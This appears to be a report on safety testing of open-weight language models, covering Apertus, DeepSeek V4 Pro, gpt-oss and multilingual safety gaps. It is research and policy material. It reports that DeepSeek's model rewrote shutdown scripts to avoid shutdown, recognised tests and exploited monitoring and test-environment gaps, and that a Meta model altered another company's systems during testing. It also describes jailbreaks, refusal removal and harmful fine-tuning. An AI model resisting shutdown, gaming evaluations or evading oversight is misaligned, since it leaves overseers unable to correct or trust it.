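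Outside organisations can test a model before its weights are published. According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), Apertus's developers gave three outside organisations access to version 1.5 before its release. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tested the model's usefulness for cyberattacks. Spiez Lab, part of the Swiss civil protection office, tested its knowledge of chemical, biological and similar weapons. The defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed its overall risk.

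Defenders of publication can fairly answer that the provider picks these evaluators and the public has to trust their reports. Anyone can rerun the benchmarks if the developers publish the weights and the evaluation code, as Apertus's developers do. Publication is therefore a strong check on an evaluation once someone has done one.

Correction is the weakest step in the argument. The signatories of the industry letter concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5, released about ten months after 1.0, refuses requests for help with child sexual abuse much more reliably than 1.0. But anyone who kept version 1.0 doesn't get that improvement, and neither do derivatives of 1.0 unless someone rebuilds them.

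The Swiss AI Initiative advises users to download new weights every six months, mainly so that requests to delete personal data take effect. It also collects email addresses at download, which helps it tell people about updates. Open-source software also depends on users to install updates, but an unpatched program mostly endangers the people who rely on it, so they have a reason to update, while someone who wants a model to help with abuse has a reason to keep the old copy.

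Another AI Act recital that Castro reproduces addresses this difficulty. It calls early contact with the AI Office especially important for planned open releases, because compliance measures may be harder to implement after release.

### What Apertus's developers publish and claim

If openness could replace an evaluation for any model, it should do so for Apertus, whose developers publish almost everything. They release the weights, intermediate versions, training data, training code and evaluation code, along with a charter of the principles they want the model to follow.

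Lists of what a developer has published can give a misleading impression of safety. The European Open Source AI Index rates models on 14 criteria, such as data, weights, code, documentation and licence, but none is specifically about safety testing.

The developers' legal statements are also limited mainly to data and transparency. In its launch announcement, EPFL mentioned "due consideration" for Swiss data protection law, Swiss copyright law and the AI Act's transparency obligations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their data filtering to comply with the Act's "data provisions". For version 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) published the summary of training content that the Act requires. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, the announcement of that release, describes openness as supporting other organisations' compliance efforts and reports no safety results.

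| Subject | What the developers publish or state | What it shows about harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Weights, data, code, charter and training summary | Nothing directly, but outsiders can investigate |
| Copyright | Openly available data only; websites' opt-outs respected, even retroactively; training designed to limit word-for-word recall | Very little |
| Data protection | Filters for personal data; a contact for deletion requests; new weights at least twice a year | Little, apart from leaks of personal data |
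| Safety testing | Benchmarks, manual tests and outside evaluators | Direct evidence, for the languages tested |

None of these statements is a claim that Apertus passed a safety evaluation required by the AI Act, and it probably didn't need one. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Training version 1.5 on about 2 trillion more tokens added another 8.4 × 10^23 by the usual formula. The total of roughly 7.6 × 10^24 is about three-quarters of the systemic-risk threshold, not counting post-training and any synthetic data.

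The developers don't present openness as a substitute for testing either. Their safety advisory for version 1.0 tells users to deploy the model only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing".

### Which safety tests Apertus has had, and in which languages

For version 1.0, Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks in English:

- BBQ, for social bias
- ToxiGen, for recognising toxic text
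- RealToxicityPrompts, for producing toxic text (a 10% sample)
- HarmBench, for answering harmful requests

On HarmBench, the larger model produced harmful output for 10.3% of direct requests and 36.2% of requests that used jailbreaks written by people. The developers deliberately didn't work on jailbreak resistance. They reasoned that anyone can undo it in an open model, so whoever deploys the model must supply guardrails.

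They also used LinguaSafe, which covers Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, Czech, English, Hungarian, Korean, Malay, Russian, Serbian, Thai and Vietnamese. The larger model's scores differed little between languages. For crime and illegal activity, where a lower score is better, they ranged from 38.1 in Vietnamese to 44.0 in Korean, with English at 39.1. This is mildly reassuring, but the scores are weighted by severity, and the test includes multiple-choice questions about which prompts are unsafe, which a model can answer correctly and still comply with a dangerous request.

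Those twelve languages don't include any African language or any of Switzerland's four national languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh). The developers acknowledge that their safety tests don't cover every language in their training data.

For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues list 15 safety and alignment benchmarks. Thirteen use a single language, PolygloToxicityPrompts covers seven languages, and Aya Redteaming covers eight. But the developers tested the model's general and regional knowledge in as many as 45 languages. The July model page names a multilingual jailbreak test, MultiJail, that the technical report doesn't list, and it omits Aya Redteaming, which the report includes.

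The manual tests are more informative. Testers worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic, which they chose as a low-resource language. For the most dangerous subjects, they also tested "abliterated" copies, which are altered so that they no longer refuse. These copies produced realistic-looking recipes for chemical and other weapons, but none had enough information to work from or added anything to what is on the web.

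The model refused weapons requests less often in Serbian than in the other four languages. It consistently warned users about harmful health advice in those four languages, but not in Serbian. Version 1.0 had also handled medical misinformation worse in lower-resource languages.

The developers judged the model safe to release anyway. This seems reasonable for weapons, since even copies that never refused gave little real help. Health advice is different because the person at risk is an ordinary user who believes the answer, and the warning is the main protection. Serbian was also the only low-resource language tested, so its result raises doubts about the others.

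Apertus 1.5's developers used the manual tests to decide whether to release the model. They published the weights on 14 July but didn't publish the full technical report until October. Anyone choosing a model in August could download Apertus 1.5 and read the names of its safety benchmarks, but had to wait for the detailed results.

### When "open source" is the wrong label

Some providers call a model open source although it doesn't meet the conditions, a practice critics call open-washing. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) objects that providers declare their own status and regulators lack the means to check it. It reports that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences and 88% are accessible in the EU, but only 12% disclose basic training data. It also accuses Meta of passing off Llama as open source while hiding its training data.

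The 12% figure doesn't show that the other models fail to qualify for the exemption, since Article 53(2) doesn't require a provider to publish its training data.

The licence is a better place to look for false claims because anyone can read it, which makes it much easier to check than a provider's compute figure. Cerqueira Da Costa's point about enforcement abroad is stronger, since a provider that gives its model away and has no office or revenue in the EU has little to lose there.

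A false claim to the exemption matters most below the systemic-risk threshold, where exempt providers don't have to document their tests. A provider that wrongly relied on the exemption might have no record of which languages it tested, if any.

Even Apertus is a borderline case, because users must share their email address and username to download it, and the Commission could treat that as a form of payment. The developers use these details to record acceptance of their usage policy and to send updates, and it is debatable whether those uses fit the exception for security. The answer matters fairly little, though, because the developers already publish much of the documentation they would owe if the details counted as payment.

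### The case for lighter duties

Evaluation requirements can stop useful releases. A large company can absorb the cost, but Castro points out that the rules are harder to follow for projects built by scattered contributors with no company behind them. Such small teams may be the only ones willing to adapt a model to a neglected language. The industry letter's signatories add that people defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

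Another argument rests on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* traces this idea to a 2023 brief by Stanford and Princeton researchers, who also said open models make the technology easier to scrutinise independently. Apertus 1.5 does well by this standard. Orange Cyberdefense found it significantly less useful for cyberattacks than other common open-weight models. Its abliterated version was no more likely to help with child sexual abuse than abliterated versions of other models. Delaying such a model's release for months of frontier-style testing would probably achieve little.

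But the developers know this only because they tested it. Marginal risk can also be higher in a language that other models handle badly. Hernández-Cano and colleagues worried that Apertus would improve disinformation in low-resource languages, so they tested for this separately. In the languages they tried, common detectors still recognised Apertus's text as machine-written.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a way to encourage open releases while still requiring evaluation. Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including theft of their models. Under the proposal, companies that claim this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

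The "safe harbor for open weights" offers protection from antitrust law, not from safety rules, and the evaluation is a condition of release. A fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to pass a model on time. If they worked only in English, a pass would also be little evidence that the model is safe for Vietnamese speakers.

### The case for keeping them

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that publishing a model's weights shouldn't exempt it from tests it would otherwise face. Its best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During cybersecurity testing, the model reached the internet because of an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began offering the model through an API. It plans to publish the weights of the next version,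 1.2. Meta can still restrict access to 1.1, but it couldn't recall published weights that people had been downloading for four weeks.

A common objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is only partly convincing, since a closed model's host can monitor fine-tuning and close accounts.

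Dangerous-capability evaluations don't depend on safeguards, and they matter more if users can easily remove a model's refusals. MacCarthy mentions a researcher who asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but it would take an evaluation to find out whether the instructions were any good.

Another objection is that governments can't enforce a ban on an open model that fails its tests. MacCarthy answers that US law can be applied to the download sites and cloud companies most people depend on. Enforcing a ban through them would make a dangerous model harder to get, especially one too large for ordinary hardware, though testing before release would be more effective. NTIA recommended that the US government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. *Beyond the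 Binary* (2026) goes further and would allow open release only with credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks.

The case against exempting all open-weight models from evaluation is stronger than the case for it, but it doesn't justify the same duties for every model. A model's capabilities are a better guide to how much testing it needs than whether its weights are public. For a small multilingual model, a reasonable minimum would be to publish, along with the weights, the safety results for each language tested and a list of the supported languages that nobody tested. Apertus's developers came fairly close to this and included the unflattering results in Serbian.

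## Choosing what to test: the hosted service, the bare weights or a modified copy

When a provider publishes safety results with its weights, readers need to know whether the testers used the hosted service, the bare weights or a modified copy, because the same model can score very differently in each form.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an extreme case of how much modifying a model can change its test results. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave it long-answer questions about creating biological threats. As released, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy they had retrained to comply and to do better at biology beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. A casual user would get the refusals, but a skilled attacker could retrain the same download to get the higher score.

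### Which forms an open release creates

An open release makes the bare weights available, lets people make modified copies, and can lead to several hosted services. NVIDIA (2026) began offering DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on its own platform on 24 August, 11 days after the weights appeared, under its own terms of service. Each host chooses its own guardrails, so a test of DeepSeek's service doesn't cover NVIDIA's, even though the weights are the same.

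Some results from the served model carry over to the bare weights. Guardrails usually make harmful output rarer, so if the served model readily helps with fraud, the bare weights almost certainly will too. But the bare weights may still help when the served model refuses.

Testing a modified copy can provide reassurance about dangerous capabilities. If skilled testers have tried hard to make a copy dangerous and it still has little dangerous capability, the published model is unlikely to have more. Such a result doesn't rule out everyday harms such as bad medical advice, which don't require much capability.

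For an open release, testing the hosted service is the least informative option, though it is often the easiest because the API is already running. A provider that can run only one round of tests should run it on the bare weights, since it is about to publish them. If the model might have dangerous capabilities, the provider also needs to test a modified copy.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

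Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares one open-weight model with and without guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms, although DeepSeek still chose the evaluator.

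The assessment consists of 36 tests, which Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) breaks down as follows:

- 16 tests of what the model can do
- 13 tests of how it behaves, including its willingness to assist dangerous uses
- 7 tests of how well it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards

Concordia compared DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 with four other models: DeepSeek's April version (V4 Pro 0424), Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Sol. V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas tested.

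| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may make some laboratory troubleshooting and the reading of DNA and protein sequences easier |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but isn't the strongest of the models tested |
| Harmful manipulation | Worse at covert manipulation than the April version; avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more often than before, but still clearly less than the other models |
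| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly over long periods |

Le Monde Informatique points out that the model's high scores on some biology tasks don't establish that it could help at every stage of making a biological weapon.

Safety had improved substantially since April, but it depended heavily on the guardrails. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia also attacked the safeguards with adaptive jailbreaks, in which testers change their approach based on the model's responses. These attacks lowered safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area.

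Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Every area had lost about 40 points or more, so if the two sets of figures use the same scale, guardrails recovered less than half of the loss in the area with the smallest gain. Even a hosted model can therefore remain fairly easy to misuse. With guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but that finding doesn't apply to the bare weights.

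The research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas, according to *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026). In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese AI-safety group had seen DeepSeek's latest model disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

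### What the DeepSeek results leave open

Concordia worked entirely through an API, so its testers saw the model's answers but did not examine or change the weights. Its unguarded results reasonably approximate the behavior of the bare weights, but they do not test a modified copy. The jailbreak results give some idea of what happens when a user works around the safety training, but someone with the weights can go further and train it away.

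The model also often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, particularly on benchmarks for shutdown resistance and for misbehavior by AI agents. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so neither 40% nor 12% is a good estimate of how often the behavior would occur there. The difference between the two figures is probably more reliable, since test recognition could affect both.

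Concordia also noticed a tendency to search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. It found few exact shortcuts, so this probably didn't inflate the capability scores much.

Concordia's summary names the risk areas and the comparison models but not the test languages, so readers can't tell from the headline figures whether the guardrails work as well in Hindi as in Chinese or English. A company planning a Hindi service should look for results by language in the full 84-page report, and run its own tests if it finds none.

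The assessment appeared about 15 weeks after DeepSeek published the weights, too late to help anyone deciding in August whether to download them. Stan reports that Tencent had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. DeepSeek's December risk policy now also provides for testing models without safeguards before an open release.

### Training a dangerous copy on purpose

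In worst-case testing, a provider trains a private copy of its own model to be as dangerous as possible and measures the result. Determined attackers may do the same after release, so the provider tries to find out beforehand how dangerous they could make the model.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI explain that developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. Those figures don't apply to someone willing to retrain the model.

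The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and computing time worth millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They modified gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, in two ways:

- They trained a copy to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, with its general abilities intact.
- They trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

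They left out a third category in OpenAI's risk framework, AI self-improvement, because they judged the model to be far from dangerous there.

The researchers tested whether these copies reached the level that OpenAI's framework calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond the help they could already get. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so o3 was a convenient comparison. The researchers also compared the copies with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much the release would add to what people could already download.

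On OpenAI's four biology benchmarks, the modified copy scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. But on most of OpenAI's benchmarks, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss.

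Extra training barely improved the copy's cybersecurity performance. Its slight gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss matched or trailed o3. None of the models completed the simulated network attacks without hints. The original had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches.

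OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports results separately for the default model and the adversarially trained copy. This is good practice for any open release because readers can see which results apply to which version.

### How convincing the gpt-oss result is

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the worst case. Their training data was limited and their tools were basic. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for steps in a real attack. On the other hand, they didn't retrain the other open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

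They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of open releases could reach High even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the seven on drawing out the model's capabilities but only two of the six on additional evaluations. METR considered six of the 17 highly urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those and partly addressed the sixth.

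OpenAI partly addressed the recommendation to set clear criteria for what counts as High. It replied that it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see the modified copy's scores but not the thresholds they were judged against. This is the most serious criticism of the study, because the safety claim depends on the model having stayed below those thresholds.

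METR's review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR's recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Concordia had more freedom when working for DeepSeek, but OpenAI's study examined the form of the model that matters most for serious misuse of an open release.

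Considering only the imagined attacker leaves out one plausible route to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and publishes the new weights. An attacker less capable than the imagined one could then start from a model that is already much better at biology.

Providers of later models can't reuse the gpt-oss result. The best open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than o3, so they need a new test with a current baseline.

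The published scores are not broken down by language. This matters less in a worst-case test, because a skilled attacker can work in whichever language the model handles best and translate the answers. It is therefore sensible to test a dangerous copy only in its strongest language. It would be a mistake to test the bare weights that way, because an ordinary user asking for health advice in Hausa can't choose the model's strongest language.

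### Which later releases did the same

There is little sign that the full method has become standard. The clearest later example, Apertus 1.5, is only partial. Its developers tested copies that no longer refused requests, which corresponds to OpenAI's anti-refusal training, but a copy trained to be more dangerous is a harder test. Concordia's work on DeepSeek did not involve retraining.

A provider's general description of its testing doesn't show which version of the model it tested. Thinking Machines Lab, which released the open-weight Inkling models in July 2026, commits to "robust safety testing" in the abstract of *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). That phrase could cover anything from counting refusals to training a dangerous copy. Someone checking a release should look for separate scores for a modified copy and a description of how much effort and money went into making it.

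Others want tests of modified copies to become routine. A 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls for developers to test how well a model resists the removal of its refusals before releasing the model openly, and for obligations to extend to the companies that host models. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) offers a testing framework that measures a model's safety and general ability throughout harmful retraining, so it can show whether safety collapses almost immediately or only after a lot of work. Most evaluations miss this difference because they measure only before and after retraining.

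### Harmful training in one language affects the others

A multilingual model uses the same weights for all its languages, so retraining it in one language can change its behavior in the others. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, measured this in two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct. They trained each model briefly on a small set of harmful examples in a single language, then tested it in nine: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Russian and Tagalog.

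Harmful-output rates rose substantially across the languages, whichever one the researchers had used for training. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed it was, which reduces false alarms. The models could still answer general-knowledge questions in several languages, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the increase.

Much of a model's safety training seems to be stored in weights that its languages share. Poppi and colleagues found that changing 20% of a model's weights was enough to undo its safety training in every language they tested. The idea of shared safety weights is still compatible with evidence that refusals learned in English carry over poorly to low-resource languages. A language may be only weakly connected to the shared safeguards and still lose what protection it has when they fail.

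Safety training in many languages therefore doesn't give a provider many independent barriers. An attacker who removes a model's refusals in English may well remove them in Bengali too.

### Harmless adaptation can also weaken safety

Training a model on harmless data can also make it less safe. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, describe a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which teaching a model a low-resource language with harmless data made it refuse harmful requests less reliably. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) concludes that adapting a model to African languages may make it less robust unless the project also renews the model's safety training.

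The largest set of measurements comes from Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless examples in English and translate them into eight other languages, then fine-tuned small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on them. They tested 357 models, including the six originals, on 440 harmful requests in English. Models trained in another language also received the same requests in that language.

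The following results are for the smallest model of each family. The figures are the percentages of harmful requests that the model complied with.

| Model | Training language | English requests: before → after | Requests in the training language: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
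| Llama-3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

A team that trained the Llama model in Hindi and tested it only in Hindi would conclude that it had become safer, even though it had become considerably less safe in English. Testing only in English can also mislead. Training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in other languages mostly reduced the number of harmful English requests it complied with, but the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

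The Qwen figures probably don't show a real improvement. The model also became less willing to answer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training had damaged it more generally.

General ability did not reliably predict safety. Some models complied with more harmful requests while keeping their scores on a knowledge test, and the relationship between the two differed from model to model. A team that checks only whether its adapted model still works well could easily miss that it has become less safe.

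These experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may hold up better. The main experiments also used fairly intensive training, though with a gentler setting the small Gemma model's compliance with English requests still rose from 30% to between 37% and 45%. Results for languages other than English are somewhat less certain because an automated judge graded answers that software had translated back into English.

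A more detailed study of one model suggests that automated judges can exaggerate the damage. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. After the training, their automated judge flagged 17.9% of answers to harmful Korean prompts, up from 5.2%. They detected no change in the share flagged for English.

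Native Korean speakers then read answers without knowing which version of the model had written them. Three readers from outside the team found rises of 6.0 to 10.4 percentage points, compared with the judge's 14.1 points for the same training run. A fourth reader, one of the authors, found no clear rise. The damage was probably real, but smaller than the judge's figures suggest.

The judge still flagged about 18% of the model's Korean answers after the Korean examples were removed from the training data. The model also refused fewer harmful requests in Swahili, which was never in the training data, although the judge didn't flag more of its Swahili answers. So testing only the languages in the training data isn't enough.

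The loss also occurred when training made the model better at its task. When Nikkumbh and colleagues trained the model to summarise news, the flagged share in Korean rose by 4.5 percentage points even though the summaries improved.

Test results from one modified copy of a model don't reliably predict how another will behave. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* describes a volunteer project that trained Tiny Aya on harmful data. Harmful output rose sharply after about 50 examples with one training configuration but stayed much lower with another. A provider that reports testing a single modified copy should therefore say how it made the copy, and ideally test several.

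A provider can't test every adaptation of its model, but before release it could make a few typical ones, in very different languages, and publish how much safety changed. This would at least warn people who adapt the model later. The rest of the testing is left to them, although EU rules usually don't require them to do it. A university that adapts a model to Hausa should compare the adapted model's safety with the original's in Hausa, in English and in at least one language that it didn't use for training.

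### Checklist: which form to test for which question

| Question | Form to test | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|
| How safe is this website or API for its users? | The served model, with its guardrails on; repeat for each host | How the downloaded weights behave |
| How much do the guardrails contribute? | The same service with guardrails on and off | What happens after someone retrains the model |
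| How will the model behave for people who run it as published? | The bare weights, in the languages those people will use | How safe modified copies are |
| What can the model do once its refusals are gone? | A copy trained or altered to stop refusing | How much more dangerous further training could make it |
| How dangerous could a well-resourced attacker make it? | Copies trained for the highest possible capability in each hazardous field | Whether ordinary users get safe answers |
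| Did a harmless adaptation weaken its safety? | The adapted copy and the original, on the same prompts, including languages not used in training | How other adaptations will turn out |

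## Choosing the languages and building the test prompts

Testing a model in 1,000 languages for five kinds of harm, with 100 prompts for each, would produce 500,000 answers to grade for every version of the model, and repeated runs would add more. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used only 315 prompts in 10 languages, but ran each one 10 times on 61 model configurations and collected 1.9 million answers.

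A provider therefore has to leave most languages out. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

### Rules for choosing languages

Every language a provider advertises should get at least a small test, because the provider has invited people to use the model in it. Evaluators can use other rules to help decide which of these languages should get a larger test and which unadvertised languages to add.

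| Rule | Reason for using it | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised languages | People will rely on the provider's list | Languages the model can handle but the provider doesn't mention |
| Number of speakers | Covers the most likely users | Small communities, however badly the model serves them |
| Resource level | Low-resource languages have the least safety data | Failures in well-resourced languages, including English |
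| Script | Models may split unfamiliar scripts into fragments poorly | Differences between languages that share a script |
| Language family | Avoids spending the budget on close relatives | Differences within a family |
| Local threat | Covers known dangers, such as ethnic violence or a common fraud | Places where nobody has documented the danger |

A language's resource level is an imperfect guide to how often a model will fail in it. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, and 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English. All 16 Grok configurations were among them, so the pattern probably depends on the developer. These results are still a good reason to include English in every test, and testers also need English results to calculate a language gap.

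Convenience often influences the choice of languages too. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) explains that the M-ALERT benchmark uses English, French, German, Italian and Spanish because its developers had proficient judges and good translation systems for them. Choosing languages this way made precise comparisons possible, but it favors languages that already get the most attention. A provider that advertises Hausa support but can't find anyone to check Hausa prompts should list the language as untested.

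The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers: full tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. It recommends testing jailbreaks in more languages, since attackers can use any language. The tiers are practical, but a provider that applied them mechanically would do the least testing in the languages it knows least about. Putting two or three low-resource languages in the top tier would partly correct this.

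### What existing benchmarks cover

Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety papers for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) and found that the vast majority focused on English. They also looked at 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in multiple languages.

Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025. The datasets covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appeared in one each. About 85% of the datasets included an Indo-European language. Fewer than 11% included a Turkic language, such as Turkish, or a Dravidian one, such as Tamil.

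Coverage of harms is also uneven. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that toxicity, which includes insults and hate, was the most common subject. Studies tested between one and 44 categories of harm and often named them differently, which makes results hard to combine. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly included adversarial prompts.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) scores 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. Seven of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ability benchmarks. It is therefore possible to find people to write test questions in these languages, but safety researchers have done so less often. The languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indigenous languages of the Americas, remain largely absent.

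Most of the safety benchmarks use categories of harm developed in Western countries. IndoSafety, an exception, adds seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of the national philosophy, Pancasila. Only five of the 27 benchmarks systematically measure over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). These assessments are somewhat rough, because one author scored all the benchmarks and agreed only moderately with a colleague who rescored 12 of them.

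### Four ways to obtain prompts

| Method | Cost | Typical error | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | A few dollars per 1,000 prompts | The request loses its harmful meaning or stays in English | Off-topic answers, or results far out of line with other languages |
| Human translation | Hourly pay for translators and proofreaders | Accurate but stiff wording, with foreign references left in | Native readers say nobody would write that way |
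| Adaptation to local circumstances | Translation costs, plus research and rewriting | Local names attached to a foreign problem, or a prompt that no longer matches the English | Local reviewers don't recognise the danger, or disagree that the two versions ask for the same thing |
| Writing from scratch | Usually the highest, since speakers must invent every prompt | Too many prompts from one region or on one topic | Lopsided counts by contributor or category |

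A model used to translate safety test prompts may refuse because the content is unsafe. Mustafa and Wu report that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content for the SafetyBench benchmark and sometimes altered it, so the developers switched to Baidu Translate.

Translation quality varies between projects. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), people checked 100 Google-translated prompts per language and agreed with about 97% of the translations. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), automated judges accepted between 86.5% and 100% of translated requests. An average can also hide the worst translations. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts became in particular languages, but severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme results. Testers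 should therefore read the prompts with the most extreme results as well as a random sample. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) offers a workable model for the random sample. Native speakers rated 50 prompts per language, and software scored every translation.

Many human translations now start from a machine draft. XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in each of 10 languages, was produced by machine translation followed by two rounds of professional proofreading. In a check of a tenth of the translations, more than 99% passed, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). *All Languages Matter* (2023) explains that the proofreaders were also asked to change sentences that didn't fit the local culture, so XSafety includes some adaptation.

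Adaptation can be superficial. Mustafa and Wu criticize CultureGuard for replacing US Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but keeping Western categories of harm. LinguaSafe adapted its prompts more carefully, combining machine translation, rewriting by a language model and human corrections, which cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

Better prompt wording doesn't help if the model can't understand the language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* gives the example of a question about self-harm that a model answered harmfully in English. The model responded with nonsense to both a literal and a culturally adapted translation of the question into Twi, a language of Ghana.

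Writing prompts from scratch captures harms that have no English equivalent. In a red-teaming exercise convened by Singapore's government, over 350 people from nine Asian countries elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages. Prompts written by native speakers can still be unbalanced. AraSafe has 12,000 prompts by 110 Arabic speakers from eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt.

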